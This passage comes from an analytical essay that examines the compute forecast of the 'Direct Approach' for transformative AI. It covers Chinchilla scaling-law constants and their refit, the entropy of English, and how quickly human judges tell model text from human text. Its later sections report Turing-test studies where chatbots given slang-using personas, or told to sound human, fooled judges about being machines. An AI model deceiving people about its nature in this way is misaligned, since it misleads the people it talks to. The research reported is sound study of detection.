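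Ord adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse, because the best loss for each compute budget, plotted on logarithmic axes, bends away from a straight line. The floor in the formula, E, would produce this bend. The fitted law puts Chinchilla's total loss at about 1.93, and no amount of compute could halve that, since half of 1.93 is well below E. Reducible loss has no such floor and still follows a power law. The Direct Approach concerns only reducible loss, so its version of Ord's exponent is 6.5 instead of 20, which is still far above 3.

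By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Under the formula, with its exponent of 6.5, an increase of that size lets a model sustain text 1.9 times as long. Getting from GPT-4 to 10^35.3 FLOP would take between five and six more such increases.

Ord argues that laboratories paid for such slow returns because they had a lot of room to increase their spending, and because a model's value may rise much faster than its accuracy. Replacing a large share of human labour could be worth almost any training bill. A model might also become good enough to find better training methods, after which brute scaling would no longer be the main source of progress. Ord adds that people learn to think without reading the entire internet, so methods with much better returns must be possible. However, he notes that algorithmic progress so far has mostly reduced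 the compute needed by a constant factor each year, without changing the steepness of the curve.

### Liu's version and its price

Liu worked through the same argument in January 2024 and converted the answer into a monetary cost. With a slowdown of 10 and odds of 10 to 1, a judge should be able to identify GPT-4 after about 170 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Liu notes that the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind GPT models, has 200 tokens. By this formula, a judge would therefore identify GPT-4 before the end of a typical abstract.

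Liu takes a typical paper to be 4,000 words long, about 27 times as long as GPT-4's 150 words. Raising 27 to the power 6.5 gives about 2 billion, so the model would need 2 billion times GPT-4's compute, or around 4 × 10^34 FLOP. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the new model would cost $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu calculates that paying for it would take 110 years, even if humanity spent half its output on the project every year and the economy grew by 2% a year.

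The price is probably too low. Epoch AI estimated that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. At that rate, 4 × 10^34 FLOP would cost about $10^17, or nearly 900 years of world output. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because nobody could pay either amount.

Patel's Believer claims that the world could afford a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute for less than 1% of a year's output. By the formula, such a model would last about 700 tokens instead of 170. That is only a little over a page, so the Skeptic's case still holds if the only way to write a paper is to imitate scientists this closely.

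Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, meaning a transformer trained to predict lightly filtered text. It will need something else, perhaps better data, non-text data or a better architecture. Liu suggests that even copying a human brain in software would probably take less time than scaling a GPT.

This is a strong argument that nobody will reach a reducible loss of 0.004 by running 2023 algorithms on 2 billion times as many 2023 chips. But Liu defines artificial general intelligence as an AI scientist whose papers pass peer review, and reviewers judge whether the work is sound, not whether its author is human. Since a model can be competent without passing as human, a much smaller GPT might satisfy them.

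### How Barnett read the number

Barnett's interpretation was looser than Patel's or Liu's. When he presented the method online in 2023, he gave 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP as his central estimate for training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms, and about 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. Patel's figure is the top of that central range.

Barnett estimated how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently about 90% of the time, then worked back to the judge's slowdown instead of guessing how perceptive a judge is. Suppose Chinchilla could manage a tweet but not a short blog post. The formula for 90% confidence gives about 7 tokens for a perfect judge, 73 for a judge with a slowdown of 10 and 365 for one with a slowdown of 50. A tweet-length text therefore suggests a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. For a text as long as a paper, those two slowdowns give a range of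 10^30.7 to 10^35.3 FLOP on the assumptions used above, which is almost exactly Barnett's range. His upper bound of 10^40 corresponds to a slowdown of about 2.

Calibrating the method on a real model is sensible, since nobody had measured the slowdown factor directly. But it changes the factor's meaning from how much evidence a human reader misses to how much text a model can write before it stops making sense. A reader might recognise Chinchilla's style long before that point, or might miss a mistake in its reasoning altogether. If the length of text a reader needs to recognise the model differs by a factor of two from the length at which the model stops making sense, the estimate changes by two orders of magnitude.

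A reader of *Will scaling work?* objected that the essay's Skeptic misstates the method's conclusion. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that about this much compute would be enough, but the Skeptic says that "we'll need" it. The reader expected the real requirement to be far lower and compared the method to teaching mathematics by showing a student proofs with the endings cut off and having the student complete them by typing continuously, without pausing to think or correcting mistakes. Learning to prove hard theorems this way would be close to impossible, and a student who was allowed to stop and think could manage with much less training.

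Others replied that they had read 10^35 as a central estimate, not a minimum. The reader then withdrew most of the criticism but still thought "soft upper bound" would be a better description. Another commenter pointed out that the requirement could also be higher, because the scaling law comes from internet text and scientific reasoning may be harder to learn. Both points are fair, but Epoch AI adjusted its estimate downward because the method produces an upper bound. It moved its distribution closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying the distance, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32.

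### How much text would the run need?

Under the compute-optimal formulas with Hoffmann's fitted constants, the best model that can be trained with 10^35 FLOP has about 4 × 10^15 parameters, more than 20,000 times as many as GPT-3. It would be trained on about 4 × 10^18 tokens.

A popular rule of thumb gives a smaller amount of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule, which is that a compute-optimal model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Under this rule, 10^35 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 3 × 10^16 parameters on 6 × 10^17 tokens. The requirement is therefore roughly 10^18 tokens, give or take a factor of a few, which is between 400,000 and 3 million times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

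The two answers differ because a fixed ratio is right only if α and β are equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows that the best number of tokens per parameter otherwise changes with compute, though it stays nearly constant in practice because the two exponents are close. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, the best ratio rises slowly, but over ten orders of magnitude it goes from about 130 tokens per parameter at GPT-4's compute to more than 1,100 at 10^35 FLOP. Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate the best split between parameters and tokens, and in the team's own table, one method gives 292 trillion tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters, while the fitted formula gives 1,426 trillion.

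The Skeptic puts the data shortage at "5 OOMs", or orders of magnitude. This rounds up the four and a half that follow from Patel's even split between data and parameters. The requirement is 10^18 tokens, and 100,000 times less than that is 10^13, so the Skeptic is in effect assuming that developers have about 10 trillion tokens of usable text. The Skeptic adds that if existing models were trained on what a person would take in over 20,000 years, the new one would need 2 billion years' worth.

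According to a footnote in *Will scaling work?*, a developer can make up for a slight shortage of text by training a bigger model than the optimal split calls for, but not for a shortage of five orders of magnitude. The scaling law supports this. With D tokens, an infinitely large model would have a reducible loss of 410.7/D^0.28. Lowering that to 0.0041 would still take about 7 × 10^17 tokens, only eight or nine times fewer than the optimal run that reaches the same loss. With 10 trillion tokens, the reducible loss would stay at 0.094 or above even with unlimited compute. By this formula, a judge with a slowdown of 10 could tell the AI from a scientist after about 245 tokens, which is less than half a page.

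The Skeptic accepts that developers can reuse text, train on images and video, and find algorithms that learn more from each token, but expects these one-off gains to fall well short of a factor of 100,000. But the size of the shortage depends on the judge, just as the compute estimate does. With a slowdown of 250, the optimal run for an average paper needs about 60 trillion tokens, only six times the Skeptic's implied supply.

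## How well are the scaling law's constants known?

The estimate of 10^35 FLOP depends on five constants that Hoffmann's team fitted to several hundred training runs. In 2024, Barnett, Besiroglu and two colleagues at Epoch AI showed that the fit was faulty. Their corrected constants lower the compute required for the same paper and judge by a factor of about 500. The correction also shows that the forecast depends on a gap in loss far smaller than the uncertainty about where the curve levels off, which is a more basic problem than the faulty fit.

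### The refit

The Epoch team didn't have the original results, so they recovered them from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot on the chart was one training run. Its position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs this way, with losses accurate to about 0.01 nats. They set aside five runs that had strangely high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave

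L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

A program fits the formula by searching for the five constants that minimize the error, and it stops when further steps barely reduce it. Hoffmann's team averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The program therefore stopped too early, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding also made the fit worse. The Chinchilla paper rounds β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files, and this inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a run with 100 billion tokens.

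The early stop also made the constants look far too certain. Hoffmann's team estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the runs. Each time, the fitting program barely moved from its starting point, so every refit gave nearly the same answer. The team reported that the exponent for the best model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval is about 50 times wider.

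A good reason to prefer the new constants is that they imply a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann's two other methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70. The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has therefore held up well, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms it. But that advice is about how to divide a compute budget, which depends mostly on the relative sizes of α and β, while the forecast depends on their actual values and on E.

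With the new constants, the best split of each compute budget gives

reducible loss ≈ 2,710 × C^(−0.1783)

For an average paper of 5,600 tokens and a judge with a slowdown factor of 10, the reducible loss must still be 0.0041 nats per token. Solving for compute gives 10^32.6 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for four versions of the constants, all from the same set of experiments.

| Constants | E | Exponent on compute | Compute for the paper |
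|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.154 | 10^35.3 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.155 | 10^35.0 |
| Refit without the five unusual runs | 1.817 | 0.178 | 10^32.6 |
| Refit with the five unusual runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | 10^31.3 |

Rounding accounts for only a factor of two, and most of the change comes from letting the search finish. Including the five unusual runs, about 2% of the data, lowers the answer by another factor of 20. However, Besiroglu and colleagues found that including them also makes the constants more uncertain.

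A requirement of 10^32.6 FLOP is still about 20 million times GPT-4's compute. Training would take around 3 × 10^16 tokens, less than 1/200 of the text needed with the original constants. If developers have 10 trillion usable tokens, as the Skeptic in Patel's essay in effect assumes, the shortage of training text shrinks from five orders of magnitude to about three and a half. The estimate is also a little less sensitive to the other inputs. For example, making the text the AI must write ten times longer multiplies the required compute by about 400,000 instead of three million.

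### A target next to an unmeasured floor

In the table, a higher E goes with a lower compute requirement. This is because a higher E means the models in the experiments had less left to learn, so the same improvement from one model to the next closes a larger share of the remaining gap. The curve then seems to approach its floor faster.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart using the experiments. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is well inside the range that Hoffmann's team tested, the unrounded original constants and the refit both predict a loss of 2.53. But the floor is 1.69 and the reducible loss 0.84 under the original constants, compared with 1.82 and 0.71 under the refit.

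The original and refitted laws put the floor about 0.13 nats apart, some thirty times the gap of 0.0041 nats between loss and floor that the forecast needs. Under the refitted law, a model could write the paper at a total loss of 1.821. Under the original law, a model reaches that loss with about 10^25.5 FLOP, hardly more than GPT-4 used, but needs ten orders of magnitude more compute to write the paper. The original law's target loss of 1.694 is below the refitted law's floor, so under the refitted law no model can ever reach it.

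Even if we accept the refit, its standard error for E is 0.03 nats, seven times the gap of 0.0041 nats. If the curve is right but the true entropy of the text is 0.03 nats higher than E, a model would come within 0.0041 nats of the true entropy at about 10^27.5 FLOP. If the true entropy is 0.03 nats lower than E, no amount of compute is enough. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would identify even an infinitely large model after about 770 tokens, less than two pages.

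These two cases are simplified, since changing E in a real fit would change the other constants too, but they show how little the experiments constrain the target. Chinchilla's loss was about 0.16 nats above the refitted floor and 0.25 above the original one. Nobody has observed the last 0.004 nats of the curve, so any estimate there assumes that the curve keeps the same shape all the way down.

### The entropy of English

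One could also find the floor by measuring the entropy of English without a scaling law. Liu collected such estimates and converted them to bits per character, because models use different tokens. The table shows most of these estimates, and its last row gives the refitted E, converted the same way.

| Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| People guess the next letter (Shannon, 1951) | 0.6 to 1.3 |
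| The same game with longer passages and more books (1955) | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| People bet money on the next letter (1978) | at most 1.3 |
| A model that predicts each word from the two before it (1992) | at most 1.75 |
| Compression, extrapolated to an unlimited codebook (2002) | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Compression of Wikipedia by a size-limited program (2024) | at most 0.90 |
| Compression of Wikipedia by an unlimited program (2023) | at most 0.86 |
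| Chinchilla's E, original | 0.54 |
| Chinchilla's E, refitted | 0.58 |

The table includes compression because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and no program can on average shrink text below its entropy. The best program in Liu's survey shrank a billion bytes of Wikipedia to less than a ninth of their original size, so the entropy is at most 0.86 bits per character.

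Liu notes that most of the estimates cluster around 0.8 and that Chinchilla's 0.54 is an outlier. This isn't strong evidence against the Chinchilla figure, because most of the others are only upper limits. A guesser, a gambler or a compression program can miss patterns that a better one would use. Lower limits are much harder to establish. Liu gives the example of a string of digits from far along in the decimal digits of π, which looks random but has a true entropy of zero because a short program can produce it exactly. Shannon gave a lower limit of 0.6, but it is valid only if the people guessing are ideal predictors.

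Converting from tokens to characters adds more uncertainty. Liu assumes 4.5 characters per token, based on running GPT-2's tokenizer on Wikipedia articles. The original E would be 0.61 bits per character at 4 characters per token, and 0.49 at 5. The forecast requires a gap of only 0.0013 bits per character, and none of the estimates in the table is nearly that precise.

Better measurements might not help, because the entropy seems to depend on how much of the text the reader has already seen. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) replaced Shannon's human guessers with four open language models and measured how many bits per character the models needed after contexts of different lengths. Shannon had thought that this figure levels off after about 100 characters. For web text, it was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, though for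 poetry it did seem to level off. The web text results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, although the decline is much slower than earlier data had suggested.

A 5,600-token paper has about 25,000 characters, so even these measurements cover less than half of it. If text keeps getting more predictable beyond that point, a judge who can use the whole paper will have an extra way to identify a model that can't, and the compute estimate will be too low. The effect would be hard to measure precisely enough. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts the noise in such measurements at long contexts at about ±0.02 bits per character, roughly 15 times the gap.

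### Does the power law hold that far?

Hoffmann's team trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which covers roughly three orders of magnitude of compute. Reaching 10^32.6 FLOP means extrapolating another eleven orders of magnitude beyond that range.

Some scaling-law forecasts have been impressively accurate over shorter extrapolations. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 spanned up to four orders of magnitude of compute. More recently, Marin, a community that trains language models in the open, registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before knowing the result. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the final run of 10^23 FLOP and predicted that run's loss to within 0.2%.

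This forecast is excellent for a developer who wants to know whether a large run will go as planned, but less reassuring for the Direct Approach. If the loss is around 2 nats per token, an error of 0.2% is 0.004 nats, which is as large as the gap between the paper-writing model's loss and E. The forecast also extrapolated over only two and a half orders of magnitude, while the Direct Approach has to extrapolate over eleven.

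Moreover, more than one set of constants can fit the same data well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to each of four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the Delphi runs. They then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

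Part of this comes from imperfect searching. The usual fit's error was 2% to 180% larger than the smallest possible error, which means many other curves could match it. But a perfect search wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum but which disagreed about compute by a factor of 75. They call this the Rashomon effect, a term from statistics.

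The disagreement would be much larger over eleven orders of magnitude. If two curves have different floors, the disagreement about compute has no limit, because the curve with the higher floor levels off at a loss that the other reaches with finite compute. The refit's standard errors don't fully capture this, since they measure how much the best fit would change with different data, not how many other curves fit the same data almost as well.

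All of this assumes that the formula itself is right and only its constants are uncertain. Researchers also use other formulas. One popular version adds a sixth constant, γ:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The Chinchilla formula is the special case where γ is 1. Any other value changes how the shortages of parameters and data combine, and multiplies the exponent on compute by γ. The compute requirement is so sensitive to that exponent that even a γ slightly different from 1 could change the requirement a lot, though a new fit would also change the other constants.

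*Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with an alternative in which model size and data interact as they do in Kaplan's older law. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The alternative was much more accurate inside the range, but its error far outside was only about 6% lower than the Chinchilla formula's. When both formulas were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of the runs, the alternative's error far outside the range was more than 80% lower. So the Chinchilla formula isn't clearly the best description even of the runs that researchers can check, and the ranking of formulas depends on which runs they use.

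### Why the exponents take the values they do

A theory that explained the exponents would make extrapolation safer, because we could use it to predict when the trend should continue and when it should bend. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers such a theory for the case where text is the only bottleneck. It predicts the exponent from two properties of the text, without fitting anything to the loss curve.

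One property is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the remaining uncertainty falls roughly as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) The other property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, which they describe as n^(−b), where n is now the distance between the tokens.

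A model can only learn to use a connection that stands out from chance patterns in its training text. With D tokens of text, the chance patterns have a strength of about 1/√D. The model can therefore use connections up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)) tokens. More text lets it look further back, and looking further back lowers the loss. Putting the two properties together gives

loss above the floor ∝ D^(−γ/(2b))

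For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and b is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and b is 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models from scratch on each collection, and the loss curves agreed well with both predictions.

Halving the loss above the floor takes about 40 times as much text with an exponent of 0.185, and about 140 times as much with an exponent of 0.141. These exponents aren't directly comparable with Chinchilla's β, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their curves without subtracting an explicit floor. Still, they suggest that the exponent varies with the text rather than being fixed for language in general.

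The theory also gives a specific reason to worry about a bend. In the Wikipedia articles, the connections between tokens weaken with distance at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate after that. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first rate because their models didn't have enough text to look further back. If the theory continues to hold, the scaling exponent should change once a model has enough text to learn from the longer connections. The researchers tested distances of only a few tens of tokens, and they say it remains to be seen whether the theory works for today's models, which are trained on trillions of tokens and can look back more than 100,000.

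Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) takes a more abstract approach, starting from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. A few words are very common and a huge number are rare, so a longer text keeps introducing new words, and the vocabulary grows as a power of the text's length (Heaps' law). If the total information in a text grows in a similar way, a model with limited data, parameters or compute must follow a power law too. This helps explain why scaling laws exist, but the compute estimate needs the values of the exponents, which Dębowski leaves for a future theory to explain.

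### From web text to scientific papers

Hoffmann's team trained its models mostly on web pages, so even perfectly known constants would describe web text rather than scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law strictly applies only to the model and dataset the team used. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their content, so a page of advertising counts as much as a page of physics of the same length.

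Strictly, a scaling law applies to one fixed mixture of text, and all five constants can change if the mixture does. The floor, E, certainly varies by type of writing. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used a 70-billion-parameter model to score 925 short stories from Reddit and found an average loss of 2.56 nats per token, far above either estimate of E. Children's stories were more predictable, and modern poetry was less so. Scientific papers might well be easier to predict than much of the web, even though their content is difficult, because they follow conventions and their arguments constrain what comes next.

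How the improvement is divided among types of text matters even more. When Barnett presented the method in 2023, one reader asked whether a model could keep lowering its average loss by improving on text that has little to do with science, while its scientific ability stayed the same. This is mathematically possible. If scientific papers make up 1% of the text, a model could reach the target average of 0.0041 nats by predicting everything else perfectly and still have a reducible loss of 0.41 nats on papers. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would identify one of its papers after about 56 tokens, or two sentences. The formula allows this case, though it is extreme because real models improve on many kinds of text at once.

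The scaling law could also overestimate the compute needed. Developers now select their training text carefully, and a mixture with more mathematics, code and science should teach a model the relevant skills with less compute. There is some evidence that text quality changes the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. If better text halved both penalty terms at every scale, reaching the same reducible loss would take about 50 times less compute under the refitted law. If better text changed the exponents, the effect could be much larger.

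Barnett largely agreed with these objections. He replied that he had used Hoffmann's constants because they were the best available, and that the method would work just as well with a scaling law for more relevant text, such as scientific papers. He said he would have liked to include one but didn't have the data.

This is a fair defence of the method, but not of any particular number it produces. Using a law fitted to scientific papers instead would also be hard, because there are too few of them. Epoch AI took its average paper length from a survey of 120 million papers, which contain about 7 × 10^11 tokens in total. That is half of what Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla, and about 40,000 times less than the refitted law requires. A model of the size in the forecast would therefore have to learn mostly from other text, and the scaling law would have to describe how much the model's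 predictions of papers improve as it trains on that text.

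## How sharp is a human judge, and how long a text must pass?

Besides a scaling law, the Direct Approach needs the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect one, and the length of text over which a model must pass. Epoch AI's staff guessed both in an internal poll. Their median slowdown was 53, and they put 70% probability on a value between about 10 and 290. Epoch calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input to its forecast, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can identify a model's text. Under the refitted scaling law, the compute requirement differs by eight orders of magnitude between the two ends of that range. Experiments since then suggest that the slowdown varies too much between readers and between models for any single value to be right.

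### The proposed experiment

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to replace the guess with a measurement. They proposed an experiment in which volunteers read word by word and earn more for deciding quickly and for being well calibrated, meaning they should be right about nine times out of ten when they stop at 90% confidence. The volunteers would also get a lot of practice, because Barnett and Besiroglu expected them to improve.

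Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment. The closest precedent is *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), in which raters saw 16 tokens of a passage, said whether a person or a machine had "definitely" or "possibly" written it, and then saw more. The researchers first hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. More than 70% of those raters' "definitely" votes were for a human author, although machines had written half of the passages. Paying raters for calibration, as Barnett and Besiroglu suggest, would discourage this overconfidence.

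Liu sees a difficulty in working out how many words a perfect judge would need, because this requires knowing how probable each phrase is in human writing. Liu's example is "technically fork", which a person could conceivably write but which may never occur in the collection of text used to represent human writing. Simple counting would give it a probability of zero. Other methods can estimate probabilities for unseen phrases, but they complicate the calculation. Barnett and Besiroglu need only the average evidence per token, which is the model's reducible loss, but that depends on the scaling law's uncertain floor. For GPT-4's assumed compute, the original constants give 0.14 nats per token and the refitted ones give 0.084.

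Liu suggests having people tell two language models apart instead, or one model at two settings of randomness, since researchers can calculate both sets of probabilities exactly. This would show how well people weigh evidence, although telling one model from another may not be much like telling a model from a scientist. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a sequential test that software can run without exact probabilities, using only a score that averages differently for human and machine writing. But the test uses a series of whole texts from one source, so it doesn't show how many tokens a perfect judge would need.

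### Liu's estimate from "Human or Not?"

Liu estimated the slowdown from an existing game instead. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted online for two minutes with a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players were right in 68% of games overall, 73% when their partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

Each side usually sent four or five messages of at most 100 characters, which Liu counts as 30 to 50 tokens in total. Liu treats a player who is right 60% to 70% of the time as having reached odds of between 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, which is 0.41 to 0.85 nats of evidence. Dividing by the number of tokens gives roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. A perfect judge would get 0.14 from GPT-4 under the original scaling law, so

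slowdown ≈ 0.14 / (0.01 to 0.03) ≈ 5 to 14

Liu's method of converting accuracy to evidence overestimates the evidence because it ignores the games in which the evidence pointed the wrong way. If evidence arrives in many small steps, a judge who is right two-thirds of the time has gathered about 0.37 nats on average, roughly half of what Liu's method gives. With 40 tokens per chat, the slowdown is then about 15. But the loss Liu assumes for GPT-4 matters just as much, and with the refitted constants the slowdown falls back to about 9.

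The game itself is a bigger problem. Its bots ran on several models, and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4. The developers had told the bots to play characters, and some used slang, made spelling mistakes or left the chat when a player was offensive. These tricks worked, and in 26,000 chats where someone mentioned spelling, players recognised the bot only 54.7% of the time. Many human players also pretended to be bots, which made people harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to a model's loss. The players also differed from a scientist reading eight pages, because they were untrained, chatted only briefly and could ask questions.

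A forced guess also can't show whether a judge is too cautious. A judge who notices all the evidence but gives it a tenth of its proper weight will still choose the same answer as a perfect judge, who would be right about 95% of the time after 40 tokens from GPT-4. The players' lower accuracy therefore measures how much evidence they missed or misread.

### People and software on the same texts

If people and a program judge the same texts, researchers can compare the two judges without assuming a loss or knowing any probabilities. The program isn't a perfect judge, so the comparison gives only a minimum for the slowdown.

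The nearest thing to such a measurement is in *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). Each of 3,824 participants read a short story involving, for example, deception or irony, then made a single choice between two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a model. On a sensitivity scale where zero is chance, when the model was GPT-5, people scored 0.77 if asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 if asked to find the human's. GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 as a judge on the same tasks.

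Sensitivity grows with the square root of the amount of evidence, because random variation partly cancels out. To match GPT-5, people would need about 7 times as much text on the first task and 55 times as much on the second. The second figure is very uncertain because people were barely above chance on that task. Both figures are probably too low, because Zhao and colleagues calculated sensitivity from only eight judgements per pair of answers, which capped it at about 2.6.

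In their results, the slowdown seems to have grown from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu predicted that it would be about the same for different models. A simple statistical classifier, which used 12 features such as length, typos and punctuation, picked out the human answer 98.3% of the time against GPT-4 and 92.5% against GPT-5. By the same conversion, the evidence available to the classifier fell to about half, while the evidence that people extracted fell to a third on one task and about a seventeenth on the other. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people still relied on habits learned from older models, such as treating a longer answer as a sign of AI, which worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

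Differences can be even larger in conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a judge chats with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decides which one is human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time when it had minimal instructions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a Turing test in Finnish, although only 36 people completed the study.

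No slowdown factor can describe a judge who does worse than chance, because more evidence of the same kind would only make them more wrong. The judges had a mistaken idea of how people and AIs write, and a short prompt, which takes no training compute, was enough to exploit it. Inattention alone doesn't explain their errors, because in a later 15-minute version they correctly picked the human over ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 83% of the time.

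*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of the five-minute conversations. When the AI had no persona to play, the original human judges were right 68.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time, which implies that people would need about 13 times as much text to match Opus. With a persona, accuracy fell to 39.9% for people and 59.0% for Opus. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89.4% of the time overall, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which Opus identified every time. The comparison with people isn't exact, because they could ask questions and the software could only read.

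### Does more text help?

The Direct Approach assumes that evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so a judge who is right 67% of the time should be right about 77% of the time with three times as much text. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations contained nearly three times as many messages as their five-minute ones, yet judges couldn't reliably pick out the human. They chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, and the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy, and *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length when people judged simulated group discussions.

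People may form an impression early and stop looking for evidence. The evidence may also be unevenly spread, since *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) points out that fully machine-written text can contain stretches that closely resemble human writing. Chats are a poor substitute for papers, where a reader can check whether later pages contradict earlier ones. Still, these results don't support measuring a judge on a few dozen tokens and multiplying the result up to several thousand.

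### Practice matters enormously

Experienced readers are much more accurate when judging longer texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired people to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones. Five who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. Over five experiments, which included newer models and attempts to disguise the text, the majority vote of these five experts was wrong on 1 of 300 articles.

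If an article has 1,000 words and GPT-4o's text gives a perfect judge as much evidence per token as the scaling laws predict for GPT-4, the experts' slowdown is roughly 20 to 35, in the lower part of Epoch's range. The non-experts' slowdown is over 10,000, but their accuracy was so close to chance that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If both estimates were right, replacing the experts with the non-experts would lower the compute needed to pass by about 15 orders of magnitude.

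Most other groups of readers seem to perform more like the non-experts. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news text from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell the work of six models from human writing. Jones and Bergen found that frequent chatbot users weren't consistently better at spotting AI, so general familiarity may not be enough. Russell's experts had used the models for writing and editing, but one of them still caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro, and none of the 30 it wrote with instructions to sound more human.

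### Easy to spot and still competent

The experts relied most on words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and then on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. None of these is an error of fact or reasoning. After pretraining, developers train models to give helpful, tidy answers, which moves the models' style away from ordinary human writing. This training can make a model easier to identify as it becomes more useful, and the scaling law doesn't include that effect.

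Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so judges couldn't look for mistakes, and their classifier still identified most of the models' answers. In the GPT-4 part of the study, 119 of the model's 120 answers had earned full marks, compared with 295 of 400 human answers. GPT-4 was better at the task than people, but its answers were easier to identify than GPT-5's.

The way software picks words from a model's predictions can also reveal that a model wrote the text. Most systems never choose the least likely tokens, even though the model gives them some probability. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that typical settings rule out 8% to 18% of the tokens that human writers actually chose. A perfect judge who knew the settings could recognise a human author at the first such token, which would appear after about 6 to 12 tokens on average, however low the model's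 loss. The same study found that how hard a text is to detect is a poor guide to how good readers think it is.

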